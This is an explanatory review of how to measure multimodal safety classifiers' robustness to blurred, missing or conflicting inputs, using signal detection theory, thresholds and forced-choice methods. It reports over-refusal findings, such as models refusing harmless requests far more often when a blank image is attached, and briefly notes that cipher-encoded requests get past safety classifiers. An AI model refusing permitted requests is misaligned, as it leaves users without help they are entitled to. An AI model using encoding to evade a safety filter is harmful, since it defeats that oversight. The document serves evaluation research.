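# Measuring how robust multimodal AI classifiers are to degraded or conflicting inputs

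## Screening classifiers, damaged inputs and thresholds

A multimodal screening classifier is a model that takes in text, images, audio or video, often in combination, and assigns the input to a class such as safe or unsafe before any other system acts on it. Companies use these classifiers to filter posts on a platform or to check a request before an AI assistant answers it. A classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when its inputs are degraded, such as when a photograph is out of focus, half the words of a caption are garbled, or a video's soundtrack is missing.

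To measure robustness, researchers damage inputs by known amounts and record how the answers change. Some of their methods come from machine learning, where researchers usually score a model on a large, fixed set of examples. Others come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates the physical strength of a stimulus to what an observer reports about it. Much of the evidence concerns general multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures or carry out requests, rather than dedicated screening classifiers. The two do different jobs, so a weakness in one may be absent from the other.

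### The input, the output and the four outcomes

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, give a compact description of what a screening classifier does. They write it as

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

where x is the input, which may hold text, an image, video and audio in any combination, and G is a written policy that marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The output has a label y (safe or unsafe), a list c of the policy categories that the input violates, and a short written justification e. Simpler classifiers return the label alone, and the label is what most robustness tests score.

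In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the caption "I want to fly" and a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop are each harmless alone, but together they may express an intention to commit suicide, so the right label is unsafe. If the same caption appears under a photograph of a child on a trampoline, the right label is safe. Only the picture differs between the two cases, so the pair is useful for examining what happens when the picture is degraded.

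If "unsafe" is the signal the classifier should report, each of its answers falls into one of four cells. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the same four cells for human observers.

| | Classifier answers "unsafe" | Classifier answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Rooftop photo (truly unsafe) | Hit | Miss |
| Trampoline photo (truly safe) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of truly unsafe inputs, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of truly safe ones. Appalachian State University's *THEORY OF SIGNAL DETECTABILITY* points out that these two rates are enough because they determine the other two. For example, a classifier with a hit rate of 80% has a miss rate of 20%. Machine-learning papers mostly call the miss rate the "false negative rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive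 rate".

Even on undamaged inputs, classifiers differ considerably in the balance between missing harmful content and wrongly flagging safe content. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that GPT-4V, a general-purpose model used as a classifier, missed 14.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones, while the classifier it was compared with missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. *TRACE* (2026) also found large differences in this balance among 18 dedicated safety classifiers for text, some of which blocked safe content at a far higher rate than they let unsafe content through.

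### Degradation can raise either error

A damaged picture can make a classifier raise false alarms as well as miss things. Blurring the rooftop photograph until the edge of the roof disappears leaves little except a figure against a pale sky and a cheerful caption, so a miss is likely. But blurring the trampoline photograph may make a child in mid-air look much like a person falling, which would cause a false alarm.

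Experiments on general models have found errors that could lead to both false alarms and misses. In driving scenes, *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) found that low light and motion blur led CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to refer more often to objects that were not there, which could cause false alarms if the objects were hazards. CLIP also left out pedestrians and traffic signs that were there, at a high rate under every condition, which could cause misses. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) examined replies in 38 cases where a model had clearly failed to recognise the picture. Of these replies, 25 were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe, and 4 were both safe and useful. The numbers are small and the failures were not tied to any measured amount of blur, but they show that a model that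 cannot make out a picture does not always err on the side of caution.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large number of changed answers, because gains on some questions partly offset losses on others. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that as image damage got stronger, a model did worse on questions it had answered correctly on clean images, but moved towards the right answer on some it had answered wrongly. The losses outweighed the gains. The paper treats the gains as instability rather than a benefit, which seems right, since a classifier that reaches the correct label because blur has scrambled its scores will not do so reliably.

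### Degraded, missing or contradictory inputs

A tester can make trouble for a classifier of image and caption in several ways, and the results answer different questions.

The simplest design degrades one input and leaves the other unchanged, so any fall in accuracy must come from the degraded input. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026), which tested general models, added noise to images at five severities while keeping the text unchanged, then deleted, inserted and replaced random characters in the text while keeping the images intact. Severity can be given as a level from one to five, as in that paper, or as a physical quantity. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) used physical quantities: Gaussian blur with a σ from 1 to 8 (σ measures how widely the blur spreads each pixel over its neighbours), JPEG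 quality from 90 down to 10, and masks over 5% to 60% of the picture. Another laboratory can reproduce damage specified in physical units without having to find out how a particular study defined its levels.

An input can also be missing altogether. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, studied dedicated classifiers of harmful memes, and their results show why absence deserves its own test. They report F1, a score that balances the share of harmful memes caught against the share of flagged memes that really were harmful. With all text present, a classifier called MOMENTA had the best F1 on memes about COVID-19, 80.8. With text for only 10% of the memes it fell to 43.0, while the team's own classifier, which had started slightly lower at 78.7, fell to 61.0. The ranking on complete inputs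 was no guide to the ranking on incomplete ones. In a separate and harder task with three classes, the team kept the text but took it from software that reads lettering off images and gets about half the words wrong. MOMENTA dropped from 52.1 to 40.8. (The two drops are not comparable, as the tasks differ.)

The tester must also decide which inputs to remove. Breiteneder and colleagues kept the proportions of harmful and harmless memes the same among those that retained their text. *ICYM2I* (2025) removed text from between 30% and 70% of a collection of hateful and harmless memes and let the image influence which ones lost it, so missing text may be a clue to the label.

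A blank image is also not equivalent to no image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent general multimodal models 100 harmless requests that sounded harmful, first as text alone and then with a plain white image attached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them as text and 63% with the image. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's changed little, from 16% to 13%. A tester who replaces a lost photograph with a blank image may therefore be measuring the model's reaction to an attachment as well as the effect of the lost information.

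In cross-modal conflict, both inputs are intact but support different answers to the same question. For example, if the rooftop photograph is captioned "Standing on the gym floor" and the question is whether the person is at a dangerous height, the picture supports yes and the caption supports no. The caption "I want to fly" did not conflict with the photograph in this sense, because the two did not support competing answers to one question; the danger came from combining them. Conflict trials often have no right answer unless the tester specifies which input should take priority. However, the tester can always record the modality preference, which is the share of trials in which the answer follows the picture rather than the text.

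### Ordinary damage and adversarial changes

Cameras, networks and software routinely degrade inputs without anyone trying to fool a classifier. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) therefore tested sensor noise from heat or poor light, defocus, and JPEG compression, which it considered the most realistic condition. It sensibly left out motion and zoom blur because these may change the meaning of a picture. If a mask covers the whole roof in the running case, "safe" arguably becomes the correct label, and it would be wrong to score that answer as a miss.

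An adversary instead searches for whatever change makes one particular classifier fail, and that change may be too faint for a person to notice. Robustness research scores ordinary corruption and attacks separately. *MoireDB* (2025) describes the first score as an average error over 15 kinds of corruption and the second as accuracy on images altered by an attack. Some cases fall in between. For example, a person may hide a harmful request by encoding it in a cipher that nobody has tuned to a specific model. *TRACE* found that this kind of encoding is effective against safety classifiers.

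What follows is mainly about ordinary degradation. It is convenient for measurement because the tester sets the severity independently of the model, and so can give every classifier and human observer the same series of stimuli.

### Reading a threshold off a curve

Suppose a tester takes many picture-and-caption pairs like the running case, half of them unsafe, and applies five levels of blur to the pictures, where the first level is no blur. The following figures are invented.

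| Blur (σ, in pixels) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, % correct | 95 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 79 |
| Classifier B, % correct | 84 | 82 | 79 | 78 | 72 | 79 |

Each row is a rough psychometric function, which relates an observer's performance to some physical quantity of the stimulus (Wichmann and Hill, 2001, *The psychometric function*). The stimulus threshold is the value of that quantity at which performance reaches a stated level. Guessing would score 50% here, so a natural level is 75%, halfway between chance and a perfect score. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) used the same rule for a model that judged which of two charts showed the stronger correlation.

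Classifier A passes through 75% between σ = 4 and σ = 6. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives

σ₇₅ = 4 + 2 × (80 − 75) / (80 − 70) = 5

and the same calculation for B, between σ = 6 and σ = 8, gives 7. In practice researchers fit a smooth S-shaped curve to all the points at once, but the idea is the same.

So the two classifiers have the same average accuracy, but A is much better on clear pictures, and B tolerates much more blur before it falls to 75%. The choice between them depends on how blurred the pictures will be, which the average of 79 doesn't show. The average also depends on the highest level of blur tested. Without σ = 8, A leads by three points. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) gave the same warning about summary scores in *PsyPhy*, an early attempt to test image-recognition networks with the tools of psychophysics. They noted that when a distortion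 has no natural upper limit, as with blur, the score depends on the range the experimenter chose. Their curves also showed failures that an average would have hidden. When they shrank an object to a fifth of its size, its structure was still clearly visible, yet accuracy in a two-choice task fell to about 60% or lower for all five networks.

However, the order of two classifiers' thresholds can depend on the performance level chosen. At 80% instead of 75%, A's threshold is σ = 4 and B's is about 3.3, so the order reverses. A threshold means little without its performance level, and where two curves cross, as these do, it is better to show the curves.

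Whether a higher threshold is better also depends on the quantity being varied. A higher threshold is better for blur, because the classifier withstands more damage, but a lower one is better for a quantity that helps the observer, such as contrast. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) defined its threshold as the contrast at which a general model answered "yes" half the time, and took the inverse as the model's sensitivity. Because this threshold is based on "yes" answers rather than correct ones, a model inclined to say "yes" could appear more sensitive than it is.

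### The other threshold

Engineers also use "threshold" to mean a classifier setting called the decision threshold. Many classifiers compute a score before they give a label, and report "unsafe" whenever the score exceeds this threshold. An operator can change it without changing the pictures.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier scores the clear rooftop photograph 0.90 and the clear trampoline photograph 0.10, and that heavy blur changes these scores to 0.45 and 0.35. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses the blurred rooftop, and the blur appears to be the cause. At 0.4 it labels both pictures correctly, and at 0.3 it flags both, which gives a hit and a false alarm. The blurred scores are the same in all three cases, with their midpoint down from 0.50 to 0.40. The rooftop still scores higher than the trampoline, but the decision threshold determines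 whether their labels differ. The amount of blur at which a classifier drops to 75% correct can therefore change with the decision threshold, so a stimulus threshold measured from safe/unsafe labels applies only to the decision threshold used to measure it.

You can't infer the threshold from accuracy alone either. Classifier A's 60% accuracy at σ = 8 could come from catching every unsafe pair and clearing only 20% of the safe ones, or from clearing every safe pair and catching only 20% of the unsafe ones, which would let four in five unsafe pairs through.

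A classifier's setting can change its score even when the model is the same and the inputs are undamaged. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the text classifier Qwen3Guard under a "loose" and a "strict" setting. For harmful prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 84.3 when loose and 76.4 when strict. For harmful responses, the strict setting did slightly better, with 78.5 against 76.1.

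In general models the threshold for answering is usually implicit, and the prompt can shift it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models the same images and questions under two instructions. When told to abstain if an answer was uncertain or not visible, the models declined more of the questions that they would otherwise have answered. The image still influenced the first word of the reply when a model abstained, and suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal brought answers back. The image's influence is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a refusal can also depend on the image. Together, though, the two findings make a fair case that the instruction changed how much evidence the models required before answering, and that the visual evidence was still present.

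The white-image experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that the blank image also reduced harmful replies to truly harmful requests, by 5 to 18 percentage points, and hardly affected plainly neutral requests on three of the four commercial models. A lowered cut-off produces this combination of more hits and more false alarms. A tester who looked only at harmful requests would have concluded that a blank image improves a model's judgement.

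### What each kind of evidence can show

Signal detection theory can be used to work out what a set of answers implies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory as applying to any area of psychology in which an observer must tell two types of stimuli apart, and a safe/unsafe decision has that form. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how far apart the evidence for the two classes lies, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires. Facts about a particular classifier have to come from data, and benchmarks supply the most, with scores for many models on many kinds of damage. Benchmarks are good for detecting failures, but the cause is often hard to identify from them because natural examples differ in many ways at once.

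Controlled experiments are narrower, but they change one thing at a time. Zhang and colleagues kept every request identical down to the byte and varied only the attachment, so they could attribute the extra refusals to the attachment, though only for the models and images they tried. Comparisons with people add a reference point. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), for example, fitted the same type of curve to 19 people and to simulated machine participants who judged pictures that fell somewhere between a duck and a rabbit. Such a study can show that a machine's curve is shifted from the human one or shallower than it, but not that two matching curves come from the same process. The human curve also depends on the viewing conditions. In the experiments of RichardWebster and colleagues, for example, people saw each sample image for 50 milliseconds.

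## Yes/no answers, forced choices and response bias

When blur lowers a classifier's hit rate, safe and unsafe pictures may have become harder to tell apart, or the classifier may have become less inclined to answer "unsafe". Signal detection theory can separate these explanations because it assumes that the observer, human or machine, answers "unsafe" whenever the evidence for that answer exceeds a cut-off. The amount of evidence varies from one input to the next. Unsafe inputs yield more on average than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap.

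### Sensitivity and criterion

In the standard version of the theory, the evidence from safe inputs and the evidence from unsafe inputs both follow normal distributions, with different means but the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the means. A tester can't see the evidence itself, but can work out both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

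d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.977) is about 2. The observer leans towards "safe" when c is positive and towards "unsafe" when c is negative.

Take two invented classifiers, tested on equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs.

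| | H | FA | d' | c | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 | 84 |
| Classifier D | 0.977 | 0.50 | 2 − 0 = 2 | −1 | 74 |

The two classifiers separate safe from unsafe inputs equally well. D scores ten points lower because its cut-off is so lenient that it flags half of the safe inputs. An engineer could close the gap by moving the cut-off, without retraining D.

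The formulas also reveal changes that don't show up in a single rate. Suppose heavy blur leaves C's hit rate at 0.84 but raises its false-alarm rate to 0.50. A tester who looked only at unsafe pictures would conclude that blur does no harm, although d' has fallen from 2 to 1.

### Why "yes" half the time is an unstable threshold

The contrast sensitivity study mentioned earlier defined its threshold as 50% "yes" answers. A short derivation shows how much such a threshold depends on the cut-off.

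Suppose the signal is a pattern of contrast x, and d' grows in proportion to contrast, so that d' = gx for some constant g. Set the mean evidence without a signal to zero and call the cut-off k. The observer gives a false alarm when noise alone exceeds k, so k = −z(FA). With the pattern present, the probability of a "yes" is Φ(gx − k), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. This probability is one half when gx = k, so the threshold is

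x₅₀ = −z(FA) / g

With a false-alarm rate of 16%, the threshold is 1/g. If the observer becomes stricter and false alarms fall to 2.3%, the threshold doubles to 2/g, even though g, which describes how well the observer sees, has not changed.

The dependence shows up in real models too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open text models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule gave each question an evidence score from −3 (the tool makes things much worse) to +3 (it helps a great deal). They fitted a curve to each model's "yes" answers and found the score at which the curve crossed 50%. Across models, this crossing point had a correlation of 0.999 with the ratio c/d'. It therefore reflects both bias and sensitivity, and a model can have a high crossing point because of either. In 9 of the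 21 models with the best-determined crossing points, the observed share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so the crossing point existed only on the fitted curve.

The criterion c can change with severity even when the observer's cut-off k does not. It measures the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two means, and that midpoint moves when damage brings the means closer together. If k stays at 1 while blur reduces d' from 2 to 1, c rises from 0 to 0.5. A tester can tell that the cut-off hasn't moved because the false-alarm rate stays at 16%. This is a reason to measure false alarms at every severity, including on inputs where a mask hides all the evidence.

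### Choosing between two stimuli

Two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) shows the observer two stimuli at once, exactly one of which contains the signal. In the running example, a trial would show the rooftop photograph and the trampoline photograph, both captioned "I want to fly", and ask which post is unsafe. An unbiased observer picks the post with more evidence of being unsafe, so it doesn't need a cut-off for how much evidence is enough.

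The proportion correct follows directly. The evidence from the unsafe post has mean d' and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from the safe post has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer is correct when the difference between them is positive. If the two values are independent, their difference has mean d' and variance 1 + 1 = 2, hence a standard deviation of √2, and

proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

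This gives 76% for a d' of 1 and 92% for a d' of 2. An unbiased observer who judges one stimulus at a time scores Φ(d'/2), which is 69% and 84% for the same values of d'. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark of animal and plant recognition, lists these lower figures in a table for converting d' to accuracy.

The two methods therefore give different 75% thresholds. An observer reaches 75% at a d' of 0.95 in 2AFC but needs a d' of 1.35 with single stimuli. If d' is proportional to contrast, the single-stimulus threshold is √2 times as high, about 41% more contrast, for the same eyesight. A comparison between a person tested one way and a model tested the other would include this gap.

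The quantity Φ(d'/√2) is also the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard metric in machine learning. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, which is what an unbiased 2AFC experiment measures.

### One stimulus with two permitted answers

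The term "forced choice" often causes confusion. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) uses it for any procedure in which the observer picks from a fixed list of responses, including a single stimulus with two permitted answers. But labelling a single picture "safe" or "unsafe" is still a yes/no task even when the model has to answer, because it still needs some cut-off to decide which word to give.

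Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, provide good evidence that response bias persists when models must choose between two answers. They showed 19 general multimodal models 198 portraits, one at a time, and required the answer "real" or "AI". With AI as the signal, the criteria ranged from −1.10 for claude-opus-4.8, which answered "AI" for 87% of all the images, to +1.45 for llama-4-maverick, which answered "real" for nearly every image. The adults who judged the same portraits had criteria near zero in every age group.

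In that experiment, Claude-fable-5 had the highest d', 3.41, but a biased criterion lowered its accuracy. It caught all 132 AI images but also called 15 of the 66 real photographs AI. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and AI images, was 88.6%, while an observer with the same d' and a neutral criterion would score about 96%. Gpt-5.6-sol had a lower d' of 3.13 but a milder bias, and scored 92.8%.

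Showing two images is not enough to make a task 2AFC either. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* includes a test in which a model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether two photographs show the same individual animal. The model needs a cut-off for how similar the photographs must be to get a "yes", and one that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The benchmark therefore reports d' and c for this test.

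Training can also reverse a bias towards one answer. *VaPR* (2025) found that several vision-language models favoured "yes" on yes/no questions about pictures, even when "no" was correct. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". *VaPR* attributes this change to better perception and reasoning, but a stricter criterion for answering "yes" would also produce more "no" answers, and the balance of answers alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

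### Perfect scores and unequal spreads

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of signal trials, and to do the same for false alarms and noise trials. Claude-fable-5's 132 hits out of 132 become 132.5 out of 133, which gives a d' of 3.41. With this correction, d' at a perfect hit rate depends partly on the number of trials. If the model had identified 13 out of 13 AI images, with the same corrected false-alarm rate, its d' would have been about 2.5.

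*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had a related problem with text models. Every model correctly identified all the word pairs it had generated, so all hit rates were equal and any difference in d' or c came from false alarms alone. The experiment therefore could not separate sensitivity from bias. A robustness test has the same weakness if its unsafe examples are so obvious that every classifier detects them at every level of blur.

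The assumption of equal spreads matters too. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67 for unsafe inputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe inputs. The formula gives a d' of 1.2 with the cut-off at 0 and 2.0 with the cut-off at 2. Moving the cut-off alone therefore raises d' by two thirds, even though d' is meant to be independent of bias. A tester who has scores rather than labels can avoid the problem by computing the AUC, which doesn't require assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

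In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions of an experiment with text models. The experiment measured a slope that equals 1 when the spreads are equal, and it was mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. The invented example above corresponds to a slope of 0.6.

### What shifts the criterion in language models

Cacioli's experiment mainly tested temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word. In human experiments, changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would do the same. Three text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong ones as noise, and the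 evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer.

The prediction failed because the AUC rose with temperature, by 0.07 to 0.15 in every combination of model and question set. The criterion did move. On the larger of the two question sets, it went from between −2.9 and −2.5 at the lowest temperature to between −2.6 and −1.4 at the highest. The rise in AUC did not mean that the models knew more, and one of them dropped from 59% to 34% correct as its AUC went up. Cacioli's explanation is that temperature alters the answer as well as the confidence in it, so the observer is in effect judging a different stimulus. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his defence of the scoring software, which a human check found often marked correct answers as wrong. He argues that this affects every temperature equally because the answers stay the same.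 Whatever the explanation, changing the temperature changes more than a model's bias, so a tester should hold it fixed across severities.

System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's request, come closer to causing a pure criterion shift. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 text models with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, at three levels of clarity. Ten of the models received 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

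The kind of prompt accounted for much more of the variation in the criterion (c) than in d'. Partial η², the share of variation attributable to a factor once the others are set aside, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d'. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusal and 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering, and all 13 models differed in that direction. For a model with a d' of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d', which rose from 2.36 to 2.41.

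The three commercial models were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, so their individual d' values mean little. A language model classified the replies, and one human rater agreed with its labels on 72 of 105 replies. The analysis also assumes that the two underlying distributions have equal spreads, so a change in the criterion alone could have produced some of the small differences in d'. But the effect on the criterion was larger than the effect on d' in all three ways of selecting the models and requests, so the main conclusion looks sound for text models. If the same holds for multimodal models, rewriting the instructions of a prompted safety filter should change its balance of errors more than it improves its ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

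A statement about how common the signal is can also shift the cut-off. Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) asked six open text models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Each model was tested before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written, others 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to its log-odds for every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by less than that, and those of most trained models by more. A sentence such as "half of these images are unsafe" in a test prompt is therefore part of the experimental conditions.

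Laubrock also found that assistant training lowered d' on this task by 0.34 on average, and that models often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts in their answers. This reversal gives a negative d', which a shift in criterion cannot cause, because it only makes a model say "AI" more or less often to every text.

A model can appear cautious because it is biased toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed their question for 16 models, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favored using it. A model biased toward "no" appears reluctant under the original wording and eager under the reversed one. Four models largely followed this pattern, while the other twelve remained reluctant after the word bias was removed. The same method would work for a safety question, with one extra query to ask both "Is this post unsafe?" and "Is this post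 safe?" about the same blurred picture.

### When a model always picks the same letter

According to Nichols and colleagues, two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) keeps bias small in people as long as the signal appears equally often in each position. Language models can prefer a position or an answer letter much more strongly than people do, and balancing the positions then averages the effect of that preference into the score without removing it.

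Suppose a model adds a bonus b to the evidence for whichever stimulus carries the letter A. It is correct with probability Φ((d' + b)/√2) when the signal is at A, and Φ((d' − b)/√2) when the signal is at B. With d' = 2 and b = 2, these probabilities are 99.8% and 50%, which average 75%. Applying the unbiased formula to 75% gives a d' of 0.95, less than half the true value. If d' is proportional to contrast, the bias roughly doubles the measured threshold.

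The remedy is to keep the two positions apart. If P_A and P_B are the proportions correct when the signal is at A and at B, then

d' = [z(P_A) + z(P_B)] / √2

which recovers the 2 in this example. It stops working when the preference is total. A model that always answers "A" is right on every trial with the signal at A and wrong on every trial with the signal at B. It scores exactly 50%, which looks like complete blindness to the signal. It may well be blind, but the score provides no evidence either way.

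Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call this behaviour position lock and show that it occurs in current text models. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, 40 times each, and swapped the two options' letters on half the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" on all 40 trials, 20 in each order. Its recorded preference between the options was therefore 50%, the same as for a model with balanced views.

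DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same majority letter in both answer orders on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. A model that picks at random would do so on about 6, so Won and colleagues consider this lock on one letter established for DeepSeek and Opus but undecided for Sonnet. The lock also depended on how they reached the model, so the same model can pass or fail a forced-choice test depending on the software used to access it. For Opus, it fell from 61% of dilemmas through a subscription command-line program to 39% through the plain API, and to 22% with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek, it fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning switched on.

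The check they propose takes little work. The tester presents every item in both orders and records whether the majority letter stays the same. The tester then reports the share of items with an unchanged letter next to the main score, along with the share expected by chance. If the share of these locked items is clearly above chance, the tester treats a near-neutral score as uninterpretable and reports the results for the unlocked items separately, as a partial picture. Refusals need separate handling. In their own data, software that searched for any "A" or "B" in a reply had extracted letters from the refusals of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made one dilemma look locked when it was not.

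A robustness test should include the order-swap check at every severity, starting with undamaged images, because a model with a mild bias toward answering "A" may show it only when it can't make out the images. If heavy blur blinded such a model, it would give the same letter in both orders there, even after answering correctly in both orders at light blur. Giving the same letter in both orders on undamaged pairs is worrying, because it means the test never measured the model's vision.

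The size of position effects depends on the model and the prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions of a multiple-choice knowledge test. When text models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding five worked examples widened Qwen's gap to 57 points. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed most gaps in English, but GPT-5.2 still had a 21-point gap in Chinese.

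Response bias also affects multimodal models. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) tested four of them on questions with one answer supported by the text and another supported by the image, then repeated each question with the answer letters swapped. The models kept the same answer in only 75–80% of cases, even though they could reason before choosing. Some of the changes were probably due to indecision between the conflicting inputs rather than a preference for a letter.

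That experiment kept only the consistent pairs, which is reasonable for its purpose but would distort a threshold. If a model is right on 75% of trials in each order and its errors are independent, it will be right both times on 56% of pairs and wrong both times on 6%, so it will score 90% on the consistent pairs. Dropping the inconsistent pairs would make the model appear to tolerate far more damage than it does.

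### What a forced-choice score leaves out

A deployed screening classifier receives one post at a time, not a pair in which exactly one is known to be unsafe. It therefore has to compare each post with its own decision threshold, which 2AFC was designed to bypass.

An unbiased classifier with a d' of 2 scores 92% in 2AFC wherever its decision threshold lies. If it screens 10,000 posts, of which 100 are unsafe, it catches 84 of the unsafe posts with a neutral threshold and wrongly flags 1,584 safe ones. With a stricter threshold, it catches 50 and wrongly flags about 228, or 2.3% of the safe posts. To choose between these settings, an operator needs to know how common unsafe posts are and how much harm each kind of error does, and the 2AFC score doesn't reflect either.

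Damaged inputs can also ruin a classifier without changing its 2AFC score. In the earlier example, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 missed the blurred rooftop, but the rooftop still scored higher than the blurred trampoline, so a forced choice between the two would be correct. A general model that sees both pictures together has a further advantage over a deployed filter because it can compare them directly and notice a difference that neither picture would show alone.

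If a classifier returns a score, the tester can get the benefit of 2AFC without presenting pairs. Scoring each input separately and counting how often an unsafe input outscores a safe one gives the AUC, and it avoids position bias because the model receives only one input at a time. The same scores give the hit and false-alarm rates at the operator's actual threshold, so one run at each level of damage can measure both how well the classifier still separates the classes and how many unsafe posts would get past it. Laubrock derived a similar score for text models that return only words by taking the difference between the log-probabilities of the two permitted answers and averaging it over both orders of the options.

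## Adaptive procedures for finding a threshold

Testing a classifier at a fixed set of blur levels uses many queries on pictures too clear or too blurred to help locate the threshold. An adaptive procedure chooses each stimulus based on the observer's earlier answers, so most trials fall near the threshold. Psychologists developed these procedures for people, who tire and lose concentration. The evidence below comes from people, simulated observers and computer models of hearing rather than from screening classifiers, so how well it applies to classifiers depends on whether they meet the procedures' assumptions.

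### The four-parameter curve

The full psychometric function has four parameters:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer at signal strength x, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, often a cumulative normal distribution. The location of F is the value of x at which it equals 0.5, and its slope is how steeply it rises there. The guess rate γ is the probability of a correct answer when there is no signal, which is 0.5 in 2AFC. The lapse rate λ is the probability of an error even when the signal is very strong, so the curve levels off at 1 − λ. If x is the amount of blur, the curve instead falls from 1 − λ on clear pictures to γ on unrecognisable ones.

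With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.04, performance at the location is 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 73%, so the location is slightly below the 75% point. The gap grows with the lapse rate.

In the formula, λ covers a person's lapses, such as blinking or pressing the wrong key, as well as a classifier's failures on clear pictures. The classifier may fail because it has never learned what a rooftop looks like from above, or because it always gives the same answer letter.

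### Staircase rules and their targets

In a staircase, the tester makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after errors. Levitt (1971) set out the standard rules in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*. The "up" and "down" in the rules' names refer to signal strength, so a "down" step weakens the signal and makes the task harder, for example by adding blur.

The one-up one-down rule lowers the stimulus level by one step after every correct answer and raises it by one step after every error. When the probability p of a correct answer at the current level is above 0.5, steps down outnumber steps up, so the level drifts towards harder stimuli and p falls. When p is below 0.5, the level drifts back up. The level therefore hovers around the value where p = 0.5. That target is useless in 2AFC, because an observer who sees nothing also scores 50%.

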